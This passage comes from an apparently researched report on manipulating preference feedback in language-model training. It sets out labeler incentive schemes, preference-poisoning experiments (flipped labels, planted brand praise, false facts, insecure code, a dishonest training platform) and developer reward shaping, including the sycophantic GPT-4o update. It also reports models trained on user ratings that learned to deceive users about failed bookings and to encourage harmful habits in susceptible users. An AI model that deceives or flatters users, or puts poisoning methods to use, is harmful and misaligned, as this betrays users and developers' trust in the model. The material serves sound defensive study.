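regret ≤ 3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Equal weighting has no such guarantee, because it never learns whom to trust. The bound is slow to become useful, though. With 50 labelers and the weekly updates they suggest as an example, two years of training gives a bound of about 0.41 per round. A developer who ignored the labelers and always guessed 50% would have an error of only 0.25. The bound drops below that after 282 weeks, although in their simulations with five labelers the most accurate one ended up with over 90% of the total weight within 500 rounds.

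The scheme requires that the truth become known later, so that reports can be scored against it. In the 2024 paper, the truth comes from customers' experience with the deployed model. The 2026 paper gives traffic prediction as an example, since road sensors eventually show whether a route was congested, but acknowledges that ordinary crowdsourcing lacks such a check. If the later check is wrong with probability ε, independently of the reports, a labeler's best lie shifts their report by at most ε, and average regret rises by at most 2ε.

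On a question about abortion, customers' reactions would show which answer they liked. The system would then give more weight to labelers who predicted those reactions, and customers who coordinated their ratings could decide which labelers received that weight.

The proof also assumes that labelers want as much total weight as possible. A labeler might instead want weight to influence one topic. If each round has 50 comparisons and α is 0.1, lying on a single comparison reduces the labeler's weight by at most about 0.2%. Someone could build up weight with accurate reports on traffic or grammar, then lie on every question about their favourite party, losing only a little weight each time.

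### Golden questions

Companies that buy labels often worry more about labelers who click at random than about labelers with an agenda. Golden questions are comparisons whose answers are already known, which the developer mixes in with the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the labeler's estimated effort on n golden questions passes a test.

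If workers kept their effort fixed, the chance of misjudging a diligent one would fall exponentially as the number of golden questions, n, grew. But a worker who expects an accurate test can cut their effort until they only just pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss in this case, compared with seeing effort directly, is at most proportional to 1/√(n log n), and that no test can make the bonus decision more reliable than this in the worst case. By that formula, going from 100 golden questions to 400 cuts the loss by only a little more than half.

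They conclude that golden questions should have clear answers and look like all the others, so that workers can't recognize them and make an effort only on those. They find such questions by using an existing reward model to select the comparisons where its predictions are most certain. On most of the six preference datasets they checked, the model's predictions for the most certain tenth of comparisons matched the recorded preference over 90% of the time.

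Liu and colleagues also ran what appears to be the only trial of any of these schemes on paid labelers. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked them to choose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of them golden. Each person got £1, plus £0.50 for answering both golden questions correctly. Half the participants saw golden questions that looked like the rest, while the other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

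Among people given the disguised questions, those who passed got 92.2% of the other comparisons right and those who failed got 81.1%. With the visible instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised questions seem somewhat better at picking out careful workers, although with 45 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the trial can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. A person clicking at random would pass two questions a quarter of the time.

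### When AI help makes accuracy pay fail

Many labeling tools now show workers an AI's suggested answer to confirm or correct. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that these suggestions undermine any payment based only on observed accuracy, including payment for golden questions.

Suppose careful checking costs a worker 10 cents of effort per task and catches 80% of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises the worker's accuracy from 80% to 96%, and a reward of about 63 cents per correct answer makes the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking raises accuracy only from 99% to 99.8%, and the reward must rise to $12.50 per correct answer. Most of that money would pay workers for answers the AI had already got right.

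With a linear reward like this one, the necessary payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Yin and colleagues show that the payment must also grow under more complicated rules. For workers who value each extra dollar equally, it grows at least in proportion to log(1/p), because a careful worker's record and a lazy worker's record become nearly identical as the AI improves.

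Their remedy is to plant "sentinel" tasks on which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong, and to pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. In the same example, the developer could make 5% of tasks sentinels and pay $2.50 for each correction. A worker who checks would then earn an average bonus of 5% × 80% × $2.50 = 10 cents per task, which just covers the effort of checking, however accurate the AI normally is.

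A developer can make sentinels by altering the AI's suggestions or by reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. If workers get help from an AI the developer doesn't control, the developer can look for tasks that AI gets wrong, though this may make the tasks less representative. Workers must not be able to spot the sentinels, and the developer must know the right answer, which is easy for a mislabelled photograph but much harder when comparing two essays on immigration.

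### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction is meant to work without known right answers. It pays labelers according to how their reports compare with other people's. The simplest version pays a labeler for matching another labeler chosen at random, which gives people with minority views a financial reason to hide them. If 70% of the others will pick A, someone who prefers B has a 70% chance of earning the reward by reporting A and a 30% chance by reporting B.

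Better versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, measured by how often two people's answers to different questions match. Labelers who always press the left button then earn nothing. But labelers can still agree to always pick the shorter answer. If the shorter answer appears on the left half the time, they match on every shared question and on 50% of unrelated pairs, for a score of 0.5. Honest labelers who split 70–30 on every question match on 58% of shared questions, for a score of 0.08 against the same 50% baseline. Colluding labelers could use a party's name as the cue just as easily as length.

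A related method pays nothing but estimates each labeler's reliability from how well their reports fit everyone else's. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* proves that labelers can get their reports weighted more heavily under this method by siding with the majority. Hao and Duan found a similar problem with the median rule. When labelers want the system to select their own report, they may all settle on the same arbitrary answer.

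### Labelers who care about the outcome

Golden questions and sentinels give careless workers a reason to pay attention, but they do little to deter a labeler who wants to change the model's politics. Golden questions need clear answers, so the test excludes contested comparisons. This labeler can answer every golden question correctly, collect the £0.50 bonus, and misreport only on the contested comparisons.

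A developer could write golden answers for political questions too. Labelers would then earn the bonus by matching the developer's politics, and those who sincerely disagreed would lose it along with the strategists. A strategist who cared enough about changing the model could also choose to give up the bonus.

VCG is the exception, since it charges labelers for influence over the outcome whatever their motive. But in the example with three labelers, a campaign group could promise labeler 2 an extra $5 if B wins. B would then be worth $8 to labeler 2 and would win by $9 to $5, with labeler 2 paying the $4 charge. The campaign group would have bought the policy even though every labeler reported honestly and the mechanism worked as designed. Even without a sponsor, VCG gives more influence to people who can afford to pay for it. That may be acceptable for hospitals sharing a model, but it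 is much harder to defend for a chatbot that answers the public's questions about an election.

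## Training experiments with tampered feedback

Payments won't stop someone who wants to change a model at almost any cost. Security researchers study that case by tampering with feedback, training a model on it and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. They call the tampering preference poisoning, and the poison rate is the share of the comparison set that the attacker has added or altered. Results vary widely with what the attacker controls, which can range from a few ratings to the training software.

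### Flipped labels

In an early experiment, Wang, Wu and colleagues (*RLHFPoison*, 2023) tried to make a model long-winded by changing only its training labels. They chose length because companies often charge by the token (a short chunk of text), so longer answers cost users more. They reversed 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of about 330,000 comparisons, and trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on the altered data. It wrote longer answers than a cleanly trained model on 73.1% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86.

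Carefully choosing which labels to flip made the attack stronger and harder to notice. The same number of flips, chosen with less care, produced longer answers on only 57.1% of prompts and raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%. With careful selection, that share rose only to 9.9%, and the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell by one point. A variant aimed at questions beginning with "How" produced longer answers on 70% of those questions and 54% of the others.

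A lone labeler could hardly copy this attack. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can inspect the whole comparison set before choosing which comparisons to poison. Poisoning 5% of the 330,000 comparisons also means corrupting about 16,500 labels, as many as 290 average annotators contributed to Community Alignment. When Wang and colleagues cut the poison rate to 1%, careful selection lost its advantage over careless selection.

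Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculate what a single flip is worth. They study DPO on a fixed comparison set, using a simple model whose answer probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. A label for A and a label for B push in opposite directions, and their strengths always add up to 1 (0.3 and 0.7 when the model gives A a 70% chance, 0.1 and 0.9 at 90%), so flipping the label changes the push by 1 in either case. In general, a flip changes the push on the weights by

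β × (features of the rejected answer − features of the chosen answer)

whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker can therefore add up the effects of many flips without training anything. In a full neural network the change does depend on the model's current state, which makes the sum much harder to work out.

Yang and colleagues tested this on small samples from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset that infers comparisons from Reddit votes. They flipped 7 labels out of 50 in one test and 10 out of 401 in another. They picked the flips at random, worked out which model those flips would produce, and then used their algorithms to recover the flips, so each test was guaranteed to have a solution. In the 50-comparison test, both algorithms found all seven in under a second. After retraining, the model's answer probabilities were about 19 times closer to the target model's than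 to the clean model's.

That is good evidence that an attacker can find the flips leading to a reachable target with little effort. But these targets weren't chosen for their usefulness to an attacker, and a model that favours one political party might take far more flips or be impossible to reach.

### Planted answers

Someone who contributes to a public dataset can write answers as well as label them. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons in which the winning answer praised or criticised a chosen target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Planned Parenthood. They added 2,000 comparisons to part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset (a poison rate of 4.6%), and 3,500 to SHP (1%). They also used some of the planted answers in the earlier training stage, in which the model learns to imitate examples.

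Baumgärtner and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model and an 11-billion-parameter language model, both from Google's FLAN-T5 family. In each round of training, the language model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model learned to imitate it. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept rising and appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked answers after three rounds, and 18 of 24 attacks met that standard.

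Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. For all six names on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, whereas five of the attacks aimed at criticism produced it in no more than 3%. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed close to 72%, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the attack. But it would have been obvious to anyone who talked to the finished model, which brought up Pfizer or Shell whatever the question. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that this is too aggressive for a discreet attacker, who would want the mentions only on suitable prompts, and they didn't test a more selective attack.

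### A dishonest training platform

Many developers train models with someone else's software. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider a platform that finds preference comparisons on a topic its operator cares about, flips their labels and leaves the rest unchanged. A customer who trains on other topics would get a normal model.

In their experiment, the customer wants less hate speech and the operator works against this. They took 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which contained hate speech according to their classifier, and flipped the labels on 25% to 100% of that quarter, or about 6% to 25% of the whole set. With every targeted label flipped, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% for one reward model and from 66.7% to 63.4% for the other.

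They then used these reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, the largest with 762 million parameters, and scored the new models' answers with a clean reward model. The scores generally shifted downwards, though the largest version behaved differently from the other two. Entezami and Naseh warn that the exact effect is hard to predict. No one read the answers to see whether they contained more hate speech. The clean reward model agreed with human labels only about two-thirds of the time, so a shift in its scores is rather weak evidence about what the models wrote.

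### Ratings from ordinary users

The most constrained attacker is a chatbot user who can write prompts and rate answers but cannot write the answers. Some companies have trained models on such ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such user could plant false claims in a model. The experiments mostly used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and the KTO training method.

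The first experiment set an upper bound on the attack's effect by giving the attacker direct access to the training data, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 (10%) were planted examples about invented things. The trained model picked the false claim in 97% of two-option questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 63%. This shows that preference training can teach a model invented facts as well as change its style.

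The results for ordinary users, again with 200 planted ratings among 2,000, were much more mixed:

| What the user tried to plant | False or insecure option in two-option questions | Effect on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about invented things | rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the attack | almost none |
| False financial news | rose from 34% to 81% | almost none |
| Insecure code | rose to 53% | 60% of solutions insecure |

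A model that guessed would pick the false option half the time, so the 51% means that the weaker attack left the model uncertain about the invented thing but did not make it favor the false option. On open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, the model rarely repeated false claims even when Hillel and colleagues planted 40% of a 5,000-example set. When they planted half of a 10,000-example set, the model repeated the claim in 16% of its answers.

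The insecure code is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it spread easily because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often, whereas a false fact has to displace what the model has learned. By the same reasoning, a political slant might be easier to plant than a false fact, since any chatbot can already write from either side, but they did not test this.

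They also repeated the invented-claims attack with DPO instead of KTO. They call the effects comparable, although they report only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. The choice of training method may matter more than they suggest.

### Random mistakes and deliberate ones

Deliberately chosen label flips do much more damage per label than the scattered mistakes of honest labelers, which developers routinely train on without disaster. When 100 labels split 70–30 in favour of A, ten deliberate flips cut A's share to 60%. It would take 25 random flips to do the same on average, because about 17.5 would count against A and 7.5 in its favour. A strategic group could put B ahead with 21 flips, but random flips would be expected to reverse the majority only if they hit more than half of the labels.

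Wu measured the effect of random mistakes by swapping labels in HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training comparisons, and training two kinds of reward model on the result. Wu then compared their reward margins, the average score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer on comparisons held back from training. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

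Pairwise accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, fell only slightly when labels were randomly swapped. It measures how often the preferred answer gets the higher score, and random swaps shrink the gaps between scores but mostly preserve their order. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. At 10%, the model changed which answer it scored higher in about 11% of the test comparisons, but corrections offset most of the new errors.

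The damage to the reward models still affected the answers that a language model would give. Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let the damaged reward models pick the best, and scored the picks with a clean reward model. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and it vanished at 50%. Yet every damaged reward model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

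Which labels were swapped mattered even more than how many. Wu ran two more tests that each swapped 30% of labels, one on the comparisons with the widest score gaps and the other on those with the narrowest. Swapping the clear cases left most of the margin in place, but swapping the close calls nearly eliminated it and reversed DeBERTa's ranking in 40% of test comparisons, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. A false vote also looks most like an honest one on close calls, so a strategic labeler who concentrates on them has more influence and is harder to detect.

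### Whether people notice that their choices have changed

Wu's swapping test suggests that labelers would be a poor check on a platform that altered their labels. Each of 50 people recruited through Prolific compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, they saw the chosen answer on a new page and were asked for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to detect 91% of these swaps.

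Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four swaps. In 21% of cases, the reason they gave drew on the answer they had rejected. One person had preferred one account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. In about a third of cases, the reason still matched the original choice, which suggests that some people remembered what they had liked without noticing the swap.

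Psychologists call this choice blindness and have also found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. The page displayed one answer at a time, which made the swap harder to catch than on a labeling tool that shows both answers together. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of their choices may have been too close to random for anyone to remember. The earlier studies of moral opinions found that people often don't notice when their views are reversed, though they might well notice if the view were about abortion.

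### Harm to a small group of users

User ratings can teach a model harmful behavior even when no one is attacking the system. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users wanted support for a harmful habit and gave the model a thumbs-up when it supported them. In another, the model's booking tool failed, and the users disliked hearing about errors. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged the habits and claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

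Williams and colleagues then changed most of the simulated users in the harmful-habit setting so that they rewarded honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were still susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If a model gives dangerous encouragement to every susceptible user and nobody else, 2% of its answers are bad, and a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing none of them. The models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A strategic group of users who wanted the model to treat them differently could presumably exploit the same mechanism if something in their messages set them apart.

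The susceptible users in the simulation were easy to spot because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Real users give fainter clues, but their conversations are longer, and some products draw on earlier ones.

### Whether honest feedback dilutes an attack

Hillel and colleagues found that a few dishonest ratings about their false financial news could change a model's answers even when mixed with many honest ones. To test whether the honest ratings would dilute the dishonest ones, as companies with millions of users can argue, they mixed 100 planted ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, a poison rate of about 1%. The model still chose the false headline in 73% of two-option questions, compared with 34% before training. They conclude that the number of planted examples matters more than their share, and they cite a 2025 study by Souly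 and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about data poisoning in general.

However, Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of comparisons an attacker must add to mislead RLHF grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. If that holds in practice, an attack's success depends on the share of comparisons the attacker contributes, and a large company is much safer than a small one.

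The two findings are easier to reconcile because honest feedback dilutes an attack mainly when it covers the same question. If 900 honest people vote for A and 100 attackers vote for B, the Bradley-Terry score gap is ln(900/100) = 2.2. Adding 10,000 honest votes on unrelated prompts does not change the gap, provided the model can fit the prompts separately. Increasing the honest votes on this pair to 10,000 raises the gap to ln(10,000/100) = 4.6.

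Hillel and colleagues drew their ordinary ratings from a general-purpose dataset, most of which presumably had nothing to do with false stock market headlines. They give a similar explanation, that the ordinary ratings mostly push the model in directions unrelated to the attack. Few Reddit questions call for an opinion on Coca Cola, so the success of *Best-of-Venom* at a 1% poison rate is consistent with this explanation too.

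On this account, rare topics are the least protected. An attacker who invents an animal has no honest votes to outnumber. On a widely discussed question, the number of false votes needed grows with the number of honest ones. If 1,000 people split 55–45, an attacker must add more than 100 votes to reverse the majority, and if 10,000 people split the same way, more than 1,000. A company that wants protection from false votes on abortion or immigration needs plenty of honest feedback on those subjects, and its total number of ratings is a poor measure of whether it has enough.

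The evidence for this account is limited. The 73% figure comes from two-option questions about one kind of false claim. On open questions, planted ratings had little effect, even when their number or share was large. Real models also share parameters across topics, so unrelated feedback probably does dilute an attack a little.

### From small models to deployed ones

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. It's unclear whether larger models are more or less vulnerable to tampering. Gemma-2-2B tolerated twice as many random swaps as the much smaller DeBERTa, but the two differ in design as well as size, and tolerance of random swaps is weak evidence of tolerance of deliberately chosen ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that shrinking their reward model gave no protection. Companies also train their models in many rounds and on several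 kinds of feedback, while these experiments used one round or a few, so later training might remove a planted behaviour or reinforce it.

In the attack experiments, researchers also simulated the senders, usually with a clear goal and full control over every planted example. A real group of labelers would have to recruit members, agree on a goal and avoid detection. Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that fails, so the published success rates are probably higher than a typical attacker would achieve.

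The biggest gap is that the attackers planted things that are easy to count but much narrower than a value: longer answers, brand names, false headlines and insecure code. The hate speech experiment comes closest to a value, but it measured reward scores. None of the experiments tested whether, for example, slanted votes on tax questions would also change what a model says about immigration, which would matter to a labeler who wants to shift a model's politics.

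### Defences tested in training

The simplest defence is to remove suspicious examples. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons that their reward model fit worst, then retrained. The share of prompts with longer answers fell from 73.1% to 65.3%, so most of the attack's effect remained. Harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, probably because the filter also removed untampered labels on difficult cases, which are the most important ones for safety training.

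Robust training losses keep all the examples and try to correct for errors. In the simplest version, every label has the same chance ε of having flipped at random, so that

observed share for A = (1 − ε) × true share + ε × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

and a noise-corrected loss builds this adjustment into training. It works well on random mistakes. When 25 random flips have reduced A's share from 70% to 60%, setting ε to 0.25 gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.5, which is 70% again.

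Deliberate flips break the assumption. If ten of A's supporters switch sides, A's share also falls from 70% to 60%, but one label in ten has changed, so ε is 0.10 and the formula returns only 62.5%. On a closely split question, the correction can even help the attacker. If ten switches turn a 55% majority for A into 45%, the formula returns about 44%, which is further from the original 55%.

Wu reviews several robust losses, including one from 2026 that models the noise separately for each example, and objects that they all assume a pattern of errors the developer can identify. A strategist has good reason to avoid such a pattern. None of the attack experiments described above used a robust loss, so they don't show how much one would help against deliberately chosen flips.

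Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using separate sources of data for the reward model and for the examples that the language model imitates, so that an attacker would have to tamper with both. As a partial test, they used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned language model's answers. The reward model rarely picked answers with the planted name until most of the available answers contained it. They did not train a language model on these choices, and in practice a developer would need to know which source to trust.

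In the newest result, Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. Suppose reaching the target takes a push ten times as strong as the strongest single flip. The attacker then needs at least ten flips if they all push in the same direction, and at least 100 if they all push at right angles to one another. A varied comparison set should therefore be harder to poison than a repetitive one. The guarantee is limited because the conditions apply to the simple model in their proofs, and a developer would have to check them separately for every target an attacker might choose.

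Williams and colleagues tried two remedies for manipulation learned from user ratings. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could leave a developer more confident in a model that was still manipulating people. Having another AI model screen out bad conversations before training worked somewhat better, though in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the screening missed.

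AI judges that replace human labelers have their own weaknesses. Wu asked fifteen models to compare answers, then calmly and falsely told them they had chosen the other answer. Nine models caught nearly every false statement. When Wu instead said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

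## Developers who shape the reward, and the record of deployed systems

The attackers in those experiments had to insert their preferences into someone else's comparison set. A developer owns the comparison set and writes the training code, so it can add its own term to the reward. In the 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers identified which added terms leave a system's optimal behavior unchanged. Their result implies that almost any term a developer adds to a chatbot's reward can change its answers.

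### What an added reward term does

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the fault in a simpler case. The agent loses 1 point for every step, earns a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, and earns 100 for reaching it. One step forward and one step back earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that moves back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each step back fixes this. The two steps then total (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without the bonus.

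Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the added reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Adding a term of this form never changes which policies are best. With γ = 1, the added rewards along any route cancel in pairs until only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start remains. Every route between the same two points therefore collects the same total, and the bonus can't favour one over another. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added term can change the best policy in some task.

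When a chatbot writes a single answer and the potential at the end of that answer is 0, the total added reward is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer. Adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt x multiplies both exp(r(x, y) / β) and Z(x) in the policy formula by exp(c(x) / β), so the term cancels out. A developer could therefore add five points to the reward for every question about tax without changing the model's answers.

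A bonus that depends on the answer doesn't cancel. Suppose the developer adds b to the reward of any answer that mentions the company's own product. The odds of such an answer then rise by a factor of

exp(b / β)

which for b = 0.2 and β = 0.1 is e² ≈ 7.4. If 1% of the model's answers would have mentioned the product without the bonus, about 7% do so with it. A share of 10% becomes 45%, and 50% becomes 88%.

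Labelers who split 55–45 also produce a score gap of 0.2. To cancel the bonus, they would have to reject product mentions by 55 to 45 wherever the model might make one. A bonus of 0.85 would cancel a 70–30 majority against such mentions. The bonus also applies to prompts that no labeler saw. Real training only approximates the formula, and companies rescale their rewards, so a bonus of 0.2 may do more or less than this in a particular system. Unlike a labeler, though, the developer can measure the effect and adjust the number.

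### Levers that need no added term

Developers can get similar results in less visible ways, and the most open account of these comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When the model began to overuse emojis around versions 11 and 12, the team changed the labelers' guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions. Because the team made both changes at once, the effect of the guidelines alone is unclear.

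Developers can also shape the reward by choosing which comparisons to collect. An earlier model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model favoured English. The team trained on examples of the failure and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model, and the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. A developer could presumably collect extra comparisons on immigration in the same way, choosing pairs in which one side's answers were usually better written.

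Even a neutral-looking rule for choosing prompts can skew the data. Nie and colleagues considered training on the prompts with the lowest average reward, reasoning that the model needed the most practice on them. But long conversations tended to score low regardless of quality, so the rule would have over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold.

A company can also change the labels by choosing different labelers. If 100 labelers split 55–45 on a question, replacing ten people in the majority with ten who hold the minority view reverses the result, just as ten misreports would, even though every label is honest.

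Developers influence the feedback ordinary users give through the design of the feedback buttons. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 people who had given feedback on ChatGPT and analysed the buttons and text boxes available to them in 2023. They concluded that the interface encourages quick, individual feedback on how well the model performed and discourages discussion among users. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't advise on a subject at all can press thumbs-down and type a comment, but the thumbs-down alone looks the same as a complaint about a badly written answer.

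The weights on different signals are perhaps the hardest part of the reward for outsiders to see. Suppose a company's main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while a signal learned from users' ratings scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22. With β = 0.1, and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the trained model is candid 90% of the time. If the company weights the two signals equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.10 and the model is candid only 27% of the time, even though no labeler or user has changed their mind.

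### The flattering ChatGPT update

Something close to this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, and OpenAI describes it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

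The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It thought each change might have contributed. The ratings signal is a plausible main cause, but outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI published neither the weights nor a comparison with that signal removed.

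OpenAI did not indicate that any users had coordinated. People seem to have rewarded answers they honestly liked, and the company gave those ratings too much influence. But the episode shows that the rating buttons can affect ChatGPT's training, so a group with an agenda could have tried to use them to influence the model.

OpenAI's checks failed to catch the problem. The new model did well on standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and based its decision on the users' response. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The new signal trained the model to raise one of these measures, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

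OpenAI promised to treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a release, to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that by September 2026 contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reported that part of the job was scoring whether replies were too sycophantic. OpenAI now seems to be paying people to look for sycophancy, which user ratings had rewarded.

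### Why Meta kept user ratings out of direct training

Meta reached a similar view of user ratings by studying them. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict what users would do after each reply, such as continuing the conversation or giving a thumbs-up. In a small study, two of these predictions agreed well with the reward model trained on paid labelers' comparisons. The team still judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

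- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and compliments, so the predictor learns to like flattery.
- Some activities attract far more positive ratings than others, so the predictor can score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
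- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction more than it should.

None of these involves a dishonest user, so a developer who notices an odd pattern in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has several innocent explanations to rule out before suspecting a campaign to manipulate them.

Version 12 also made the team more cautious. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. Meta's measure of how deeply users engage, based on their time or activity, fell 2.9%, and the number of users engaging barely changed. The model had learned to score well with the reward model on one kind of prompt. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, which is useful because most developers would take a higher score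 as good news.

Meta still uses two of the predictors, those for continuing and for thumbs-up, but only to help rank candidate answers when selecting which ones the next version is trained to imitate. This is presumably safer because ranking can only select from answers that existing models already produce, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model toward new answers that score higher.

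This approach moved influence from users to the company. Meta's main reward came from trained labelers, who ranked answers by how engaging they were, a standard Meta had chosen. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long tests, but engagement figures can't show whether a more engaging character is better for the person talking to it.

### Political and commercial steering

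The best-documented case of political instructions to labelers is Apple's. Politico obtained two versions of the guidelines that contractors in Barcelona used to judge Apple's AI models, one from 2024 and one from March 2025, after Donald Trump's return to office. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the newer version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It also added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and several territorial disputes to a list of sensitive topics, and instructed labelers to pay closer attention to the model's statements about Trump's supporters and about Apple itself.

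Apple called claims that it had changed its approach "completely false". It said it trains its own models and uses outside firms to evaluate them on topics it updates regularly. The contractor, Transperfect, said it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed the policy. AppleInsider dismissed the political interpretation of the changes as a conspiracy theory.

The two versions are good evidence of what Apple asked labelers to look for, but only weak evidence of what its models then said. Listing vaccines as sensitive could make a model more careful with claims from either side. Removing sections is harder to explain as a routine edit, but Politico found no change in how the model should ultimately behave regarding Trump. If Apple used the labelers' judgements only to evaluate models, as its reply implies, they would have affected training indirectly, through Apple's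 decisions about what to fix.

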